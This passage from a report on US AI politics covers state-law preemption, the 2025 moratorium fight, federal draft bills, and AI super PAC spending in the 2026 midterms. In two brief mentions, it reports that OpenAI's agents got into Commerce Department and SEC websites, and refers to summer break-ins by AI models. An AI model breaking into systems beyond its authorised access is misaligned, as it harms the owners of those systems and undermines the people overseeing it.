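Many supporters of preemption are not accelerationists. They argue that a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so fifty states could demand fifty sets of reports on the same product. They also argue that the strictest state would in effect regulate the whole country, even though most Americans can't vote there, and that start-ups, unlike large companies, might not be able to afford the lawyers. OpenAI and the Democratic representative Zoe Lofgren preferred federal rules when they opposed SB 1047.

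The burden of fifty conflicting laws on frontier AI developers is still mostly predicted. New York's governor insisted on copying much of California's law, which suggests that states can converge without being forced to. The stronger objection to overriding state laws in 2025 was that Congress had passed no general AI safety law to replace them.

The two positions can be distinguished by what they would put in place of the state laws. Someone who wants uniformity needs a federal standard, whereas an accelerationist can accept having none. By this test, the moratorium Congress considered in 2025 was accelerationist, whatever its individual supporters believed, because it would have blocked state rules for ten years without setting federal ones.

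### From Twitter to federal office

By the end of 2023, Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, had adopted the e/acc label on Twitter. Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. After the election, Trump chose the investor and podcast host David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior adviser on AI policy. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

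These officials wanted much less regulation, but that doesn't make them followers of e/acc, and the table lists the two groups separately. It codes each group according to how advocates of federal safety rules probably saw it.

| Group | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc's online writers | Demanding: urgent claims, little money or standing | Dependent: a recognised viewpoint that relies on allies in office | Dependent |
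| Andreessen and like-minded investors | Dominant: money and prestige, but no imminent rule to defeat | Definitive | Definitive |
| Sympathetic officials such as Sacks | Not yet in office | Definitive | Definitive, but with rivals inside the government |

The online writers gained legitimacy when prominent investors and officials took up their cause. The writers' influence came largely from these stronger allies, just as the OpenAI staff's threat to resign depended on Microsoft's job offer. The officials' position is less secure than their class in the last column suggests. The president still listened to them in late 2026, but intelligence and trade officials had by then gained a large role in AI policy.

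### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, so they did not need Democratic votes. The procedure is only for budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz's commerce committee tied the ban to funding in the text it released on 5 June. In the version that reached the Senate floor, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

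More than 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures were at stake (Goodwin, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, 2025), as were nearly 100 AI laws already in force (Reason, *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). Few of these had anything to do with catastrophic risk. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). The breadth of the proposed ban on state AI laws gave people with unrelated concerns a common reason to fight it.

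State officials objected first. Forty attorneys general of both parties wrote to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators followed in early June. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium. Child-safety groups and parents warned that the moratorium would protect companies whose chatbots and platforms harm children. Populist Republicans, who distrust large technology companies more than they dislike regulation, also objected. One of them, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, had voted for the House bill but said in June that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no.

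Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee connected the three groups. She had spent years on children's online safety, and her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on these subjects, as long as they did not place an undue burden on AI. Cantwell said the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", as IAPP reported, and called it a new shield against lawsuits.

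Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day. By that evening she was a lead sponsor of an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). To explain the change, she cited her work with state legislators and parents in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Early on 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep the moratorium.

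The vote exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to defend it, and Cruz voted to remove it too. The final vote on the whole bill better shows the opponents' power. The bill passed 51–50 that day, with Vance breaking the tie (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*). With a majority that small, a few Republicans could make party leaders choose between the moratorium and the president's tax cuts.

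| Opponent of the moratorium | Main source of power | May 2025 | End of June | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State officials | Standing in both parties, their own laws | Dominant | Definitive | Underrated |
| Child-safety groups and parents | Moral authority, press attention | Dependent | Definitive, through Blackburn | Underrated, then offered an exemption |
| Populist Republicans | Votes that leaders could not spare | Dominant | Definitive | Overlooked in the House, bargained with in the Senate |
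| Democrats | Votes and procedural objections | Definitive | Definitive | Excluded but watched |

In the House, the promoters ignored these people, or came close to it. They put a major change to state powers into a very long budget bill, and at least one member of their own party voted for it without knowing the change was there. The tactic worked in that chamber, but it left them with supporters who had never agreed to the policy. By June, Cruz had plainly noticed the opposition, because he narrowed the ban and negotiated with Blackburn. But he wrongly treated her as if she could bring along the parents, musicians and state officials whose concerns she had taken up. They had not agreed to anything, and the deal collapsed almost at once.

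This resembles Wiener's experience with SB 1047, when he too made concessions to the people he was dealing with directly and underrated others who influenced the person with the deciding vote. But Wiener had spent months meeting his opponents in public, whereas the moratorium's promoters mostly tried to avoid a debate. The moratorium is therefore the better example of a measure that failed partly because its promoters overlooked somebody.

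### The defence bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, seeking to attach preemption to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories wrote another joint letter opposing preemption, and several Republican governors objected again. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said his party would look for a different bill to carry the provision.

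The promoters' lack of votes explains this defeat better than any failure to identify their opponents. They knew who was against them, because the opposition had won a widely known victory five months earlier. A defence bill in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the promoters had to win over some Democrats while also satisfying the populists in their own party, and they had no federal safety rules to offer either group.

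Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on the courts, Congress, and how readily states backed down. New York still went ahead with the RAISE Act.

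The order directed Sacks and another adviser to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave state child safety laws alone. This exemption shows that the order's promoters had learned from earlier objections. It would have answered Blackburn's best-known concern, though not the governors' objection to losing their authority.

### What preemption's promoters offered in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework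 that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

This was a far better offer than the 2025 moratorium. The ban was shorter and seemed to leave alone most state laws on how people use AI, such as those on deepfakes. The 269-page draft also included twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Wiener had given up audits in SB 53, so on this point the federal draft was stricter than the California law it would suspend.

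House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and labour unions and consumer advocates criticised it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The unions and consumer groups wanted to keep state powers, while the safety group wanted stricter federal ones, so an amendment that satisfied the safety group would not necessarily have won over the unions and consumer groups.

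By September, Senate negotiators were going further, with a draft that would still override state laws but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care was the main provision Wiener lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Two years later, people who wanted to remove the states' authority were offering a federal duty of care as part of the deal.

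Congress had dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry before it that month (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and preemption had to compete with them for time. None of the preemption proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Every unfinished bill lapses then, and its sponsors must start again. Democrats will probably demand more in exchange for preemption than Republicans did, and any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

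### The administration's partial turn

While Congress argued, the administration began to control model releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

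Accelerationists should find the federal arrangement more troubling than SB 53. California publishes its rules, and a developer can challenge a fine in court. A few federal officials, by contrast, can hold back a model by applying a trade law that Congress wrote for other purposes. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not disclose how the framework operated. The arrangement is the kind of top-down control that Jezos and bayeslord warned about, under a government that many accelerationists had supported.

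Some libertarians blame the safety movement for the turn. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. The secrecy of the federal framework fits this complaint. But most safety bills require disclosure, and if more of them had passed, Congress and the states would have less need for improvised federal controls.

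Trump's own statements moved back and forth during the autumn. In September he called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". On 29 September he and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Three days before the lunch, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

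The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as the United States stayed well ahead of China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

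These positions are less contradictory than they sound. Trump seems willing to let his officials intervene with particular companies but unwilling to accept general rules that would bind everyone, including his administration. He therefore still opposes most safety bills, but how urgently he does so now depends partly on the latest incident.

### Calls to pace development and the charge of regulatory capture

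In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were worried about AI systems that increasingly do the work of building their successors. On 8 September, a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation in a series of posts that drew 173 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

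*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the issue salience of AI increased more in a week than in the previous year. Attacks on people who warn about AI also increased quickly. Johnston, who writes from the safety side, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups.

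Johnston shows that people with money or power at stake helped spread the backlash. The evidence that they coordinated it is weaker, because people who dislike the same essay often attack it on the same day without a plan. He searched for accounts that promoted a particular story, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who think companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products.

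In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

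In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to such accusations by pointing out that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, or at least that they did not begin as a business strategy.

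It doesn't answer a version of Sacks's charge that leaves motives out. Even a sincerely proposed rule can unintentionally protect large companies, because they can afford evaluators and lawyers that newcomers can't. Mandatory testing is a better example of this than Amodei's waiting period, which would mainly delay whoever is ahead. The obvious remedy, which Amodei has proposed, is to exempt smaller and less capable models, and a critic who cares about competition could focus on where to set that threshold.

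OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years before Altman endorsed the call to pace development. The change was awkward for the preemption campaign, because some of the companies whose burdens it was supposed to ease were now asking for federal rules that restrict them.

### Did the safety movement create its own opponents?

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, July 2024) that the safety movement had provoked some of the opposition it complained about. He called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members intend. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and try to restrict the release of models and research.

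Ngo argues that outsiders can't inspect a group's motives, so they judge it by its effect on the balance of power and resist when it seems to be gaining too much power. One result he lists is an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. As AI becomes more important, he expects people who are skilled at power struggles to join in, making the strategy even less likely to work. He recommends informing the public, preventing any group from gaining too much control, and caring more that decision-makers are competent than that they are sympathetic. He also thinks that people who believe they must "ensure" a good outcome will end up trying to control everyone else.

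Salience theory accounts well for this mechanism. Accelerationists believed safety advocates had money, influence and an urgent claim, but no right to decide what other people may build. The theory classes such stakeholders as dangerous, and accelerationists prepared to defend themselves against them. Venkatesh Rao, a writer who has watched the movement for nearly 20 years, describes a similar change in his own view in *EA Safety* (2026). He used to regard its members as harmless but now finds them too consequential to ignore.

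In discussions of the post, Ngo claimed more specifically that the safety movement's hostility to open-source AI had helped turn e/acc from a set of anonymous accounts into a political force. He had met libertarians whom SB 1047 pushed toward e/acc, but he conceded that he had no documented evidence. He advised leaving some risks out of a proposal when covering them would cause disproportionate resistance. For people who mainly fear large AI companies, that would have meant leaving open models alone.

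Jezos and bayeslord published their doctrine in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before any legislature had seriously considered a frontier AI bill, so safety legislation can't have caused it. But they targeted the safety movement from the start. They chose a name that mocked effective altruism, and their notes criticised what they called its "anti-AGI factions". SB 1047 later gave investors and researchers a specific reason to organise.

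Critics of Ngo replied that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible will fight any serious limit on it, however tactfully the limit's supporters behave. Investors also had reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a wiki article on Andreessen's essay, cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires moved Andreessen towards Trump. Other readers noted that Ngo's employer was seeking far more power than any safety group. Ngo added a note about his job to the post only after readers complained about the omission. His job is a reason to examine his argument closely, but not to reject it.

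A later review of the post went further and dismissed it as irrelevant. The review argued that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties, because voters are so thoroughly sorted by party. On this view, safety advocates can rarely have both public attention and consensus. The preemption fight is evidence against a claim that strong. Republican governors and Democratic senators defeated the moratorium together, and Obernolte and Trahan worked across party lines to write their draft. By 2026, AI had become a prominent issue without splitting neatly along party lines, though that may change.

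Ngo has since argued more harshly, in *What just happened?*, that safety researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sped up the technology they feared. For example, they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and which Ngo thinks was important to ChatGPT's success. He concludes that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their aims can't be trusted with great power. This is mostly a criticism of research strategy, but it matters politically because it attacks the movement's legitimacy and comes from inside the movement, so accusations of industry bias don't apply.

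*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to Ngo's newer essays, accepts that the movement was politically naive but draws the opposite lesson, that it needs more contact with money and political power. It argues that even a partly captured regulator has more influence than an excellent blog post. It wants safety advocates to learn from people who have regulated nuclear energy, biotechnology and finance, and to design rules that companies have a reason to follow and officials can enforce.

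The two recommendations are compatible if the movement shares its influence with people outside it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the movement to get what it wants. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared the suspicion some academics still have to what people feel towards somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". The coalition that defeated the moratorium did not face this suspicion. Most of its members were governors, attorneys general and parents who wanted to protect laws they already had, and an accelerationist could not plausibly accuse them of plotting to control AI.

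## Campaign money in the 2026 US midterm elections

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs formed to elect members of Congress who favour light regulation of AI. It announced about $100 million, more than any other AI group had. Other donors then formed opposing committees, which had outspent it on congressional races by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Leading the Future lost most of the close races it entered.

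Opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 had mainly lobbied one governor and a few legislators. Campaign money can influence legislators before anyone has written a bill, because they know who might pay for advertisements against them.

### How Leading the Future's money was supposed to work

Leading the Future's first backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed SB 1047 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports from election filings that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Brockman gave as an individual, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the network. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission, and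 later added a committee to promote data centres, Building the Future.

Leading the Future wanted a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It copied the method of Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake gave money to friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few critics. Crypto committees put $40 million into that year's Senate race in Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake took credit for his defeat almost immediately.

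This method is cheap if it works. A committee that defeats one sponsor of a bill can frighten dozens of other legislators without spending anything against them, but only if they believe that the money caused the defeat and that they could be next. A failed attack is worse for the committee than no attack, because the other legislators see that the threat is weak.

### The committees on the other side

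Public First, the largest rival network, formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. It wants binding rules for frontier developers and hopes to keep both parties in favour of such rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Gage puts the company's total at $40 million.

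*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and some of its researchers also gave to Public First's super PACs. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a network that already has funding for its other work can ask its remaining donors to pay for campaigns.

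Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told WYSU that the contest between the two networks mirrored the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Her comparison is fair for the largest donors but fits two smaller groups badly. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together, which two Democratic strategists lead, announced $4 million of spending in October. Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they worry less about what advanced AI might do than about who controls it. They want any candidate who benefits from AI industry money to be embarrassed by it. Unlike Public First, which wants Republican allies, they want Democrats to be the party that opposes the industry.

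### The New York primary

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act with Andrew Gounardes, ran for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan. He was an obvious target for Leading the Future because he had steered a frontier AI law through a state legislature. He finished second to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from official filings, gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks, probably because he leaves out some allied committees. By either count, the two networks spent about two-fifths of their $50.7 million total for the year's primaries on this one seat.

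Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost to Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, who sympathises with the industry, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher also wants a moratorium on data centres. His comments appear in a news report reposted by Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. The report described Leading the Future's response to the result as tepid. The group's election-night statement did not name Bores and stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails".

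People on the safety side saw the primaries as a setback for the Leading the Future network. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the primaries had not silenced candidates who wanted AI regulation, and that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters. Hashim and Irwin called Lasher's victory "hardly a win" for the network.

The primary is poor evidence for or against the power of money. Bores lost despite having nearly twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him, so a legislator could hardly conclude that Leading the Future had bought the result, and Public First's supporters can't show that their money protects a candidate. A state legislator considering an AI bill might still notice that the best-known author of such a bill attracted $8 million of hostile advertising, and decide to work on something else. The advertising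 may therefore have had a deterrent effect that the election results don't reveal, since nobody can count the bills that legislators never introduce.

### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the midterms range from $28 million to more than $400 million. They mostly count different things.

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $400 million | Earlier in 2026 | Crypto and AI; probably money raised |
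| $250 million | 3 November | Crypto and AI spending on federal races |
| $79 million | 3 November | The AI part of the $250 million, across 68 seats |
| $72.3 million | 6 November | AI committees, as counted by the news site Transformer |
| $50.7 million | Late October | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $28.4 million | Mid-October | Leading the Future and its affiliates |

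White gives the largest figure in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* and describes it as money spent. It makes more sense as money raised, since crypto committees had about $260 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), and Leading the Future had reported raising over $100 million.

Transformer's total for AI is smaller than the one in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), even though Transformer's is three days newer. The two trackers probably count different committees as AI committees. Transformer attributes $27.9 million to the industry's side and $44.4 million to the groups that want more regulation.

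White also divides the $79 million by party, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. This split does not mean that the AI industry leaned towards Democrats, because the total includes the safety groups' money and an attack on one Democrat in a primary appears to count as help for another. Money on both sides of the Bores race would therefore count as helping Democrats.

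Leading the Future's own accounts leave about $50 million unexplained if it raised $100 million, spent $28 million on congressional races and ended with just over $20 million. Some of the $100 million may have been pledges that donors did not fulfill. Super PACs also pay for staff, polling and state races, which trackers of federal campaigns leave out.

### The general election

After the New York primary, the AI networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

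| Group | Results in November |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and Florida's 25th District |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a separate pro-AI group that backs Republicans | Lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas |
| Public First | Its Democrats won House seats in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California; its Republicans lost two House races in Texas and one each in Alabama and Florida, but won a Nebraska Senate seat |
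| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's race than on any other November race. Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million, and Transformer's tracker showed $3.2 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

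Sources disagree about how many competitive races Leading the Future lost. Gage counts three, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, in South Carolina. The North Carolina race accounts for part of the difference, because the network spent its $509,000 there on Laurie Buckhout's primary campaign, months before she lost in November. Even three losses are too few to say much about what the network's money can do.

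One of Public First's winners was Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held. Pelosi had helped defeat SB 1047. Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC that supported Wiener. His opponent, Connie Chan, was also a Democrat, so the national wave cannot explain his victory. But he was already a state senator for San Francisco, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted AI regulation.

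### How much the Democratic wave explains

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. Any committee that had backed Republicans in close races would have had poor results.

Public First's record is the best test of whether a candidate's position on AI affected the results, because the group supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. Leaving aside Wiener's race, its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican whom Public First had supported. His win suggests that voters were not mainly punishing candidates backed by industry money.

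Other big spenders also did badly. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, and Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate even though crypto committees had spent $64 million to stop him. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas. Factors specific to AI cannot explain these losses.

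The populist groups' perfect record is less impressive for the same reason. Their combined record is eleven defeats in eleven attempts, but both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they defeated ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles. His defeat is the only one that a Democratic wave clearly cannot explain, though a single race does not show that Guardrails Alliance caused it.

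Safe seats distort the record in the opposite direction, because a committee can give small sums to candidates who are certain to win and then advertise a high success rate. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, but White found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The early records of Leading the Future and Public First need the same caution, since success rates as high as theirs mostly show that a committee is good at predicting winners. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, according to a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost.

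### What voters thought about AI

Voters judged the industry directly in 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, and went against data centres in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some early counts reported fewer restrictions because they tallied places before all the results were in. The results show that having the AI industry nearby had become very unpopular. They provide little evidence about support for safety rules on frontier models, because a resident can object to a data centre's noise and electricity use without having any opinion on catastrophic risk.

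Polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 0.5 per cent named either as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). The wording of the questions explains most of the gap. Voters in the exit poll were prompted about the subject and could choose several factors, while those in the October poll had to name a single issue in their own words. Many people who would call AI a major factor when prompted would still name the economy as their most important issue.

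Public worry about AI was widespread, and campaigns noticed it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. AI probably reinforced voters' existing anger about prices and the influence of wealthy people, so its separate effect is almost impossible to measure.

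### Leading the Future's reading, and its trouble with donors

Leading the Future said that it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares", rather than treating the results as a verdict on AI. Before the election, industry-backed groups had argued that people do not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. The comparison between the Democrats and Republicans that Public First backed supports the second claim. Brad Carson of Public First saw the results differently, telling Politico that "We showed our might".

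Leading the Future has a harder time explaining away the loss of its own donors, because it came before the vote. Brockman cancelled a $25 million donation in September after OpenAI employees objected. It was apparently his second, since Gage still lists the first. An aide to Conway said in October that Conway regretted giving any money. The network reported no new donations for the third quarter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

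Hashim and Irwin argue that Brockman and Lehane underestimated both the anger of OpenAI's staff and the willingness of other AI workers to fund the opposition. They write for Transformer, which is sympathetic to safety regulation and whose reporting had helped provoke the staff, but the cancellation of the donation is a fact whatever their sympathies. OpenAI's directors had made a similar mistake in November 2023, when they fired Altman without anticipating how employees would react.

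Safety advocates took Leading the Future seriously from the start. They raised enough money to compete with it, rather than offering it changes to a bill in return for its silence. Their approach is closest to the treatment "excluded but watched", although it went well beyond watching.

Members of Congress would probably have seen Leading the Future as a definitive stakeholder both in late 2025 and after the election, because it still had money, legal standing and an urgent interest in federal law. Its attributes had weakened, though, which the classification does not show. Its power depended on legislators' fear, and White and Hashim both expect legislators to be less afraid of industry committees now. Opponents could also now use its support against a candidate.

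### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a more general explanation of how a rich opponent can lose ground. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as few voters were paying attention. Politicians gain little by mastering a technical subject that voters ignore, so they rely on people who understand it, most of whom work for business. Managers then win through lobbying, seats on expert working groups and influence over how the press describes the issue.

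When the public pays more attention to an issue, politicians have a reason to learn about it and compete over it. Expertise and private access become less valuable, and being seen to side with business becomes politically damaging. Culpepper's contrasting case was executive pay, where the public was angry and managers had much less control.

The earlier AI fights fit this account well. Few Californians knew what SB 1047 required, and its opponents won by persuading one person, the governor. The audits were removed from SB 53 in private negotiations. Public attention to AI rose sharply in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI models and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Almost immediately afterward, Leading the Future had its worst weeks with its donors.

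Campaign advertising is also a poor way to keep an issue quiet. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto committees ran advertisements that mostly promised to oppose President Trump and seldom mentioned their industries. Reporters and rival candidates made the spending an issue anyway (Fortune, 2026). Super PACs have to report their spending, while lobbyists' meetings can stay private. Leading the Future had also announced its $100 million in advance, because a threat has to be known to deter anyone.

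The theory fits less well in other ways. Culpepper's managers mostly wanted the same thing, whereas in 2026 an AI company and many AI employees paid for the campaign against Leading the Future. The industry's side was outspent by about 60 per cent on Transformer's figures, so it may have lost ground partly because its opponents had more money, whether or not the public was paying attention. Public attention was also uneven. Voters cared a great deal about data centres in their own towns, but very few put AI first when they chose a member of Congress. The Democratic wave would also have defeated most of the same candidates anyway.

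Congress would also still have to write the details of any AI law after the election. Hashim expects it to pass a strong frontier AI bill early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. If Congress takes up such a bill, voters may follow the argument over whether to regulate AI, but hardly any will follow the definitions, thresholds and audit clauses. Companies' lawyers will know those clauses better than most legislators do, and Leading the Future still has more than $20 million to spend.

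## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

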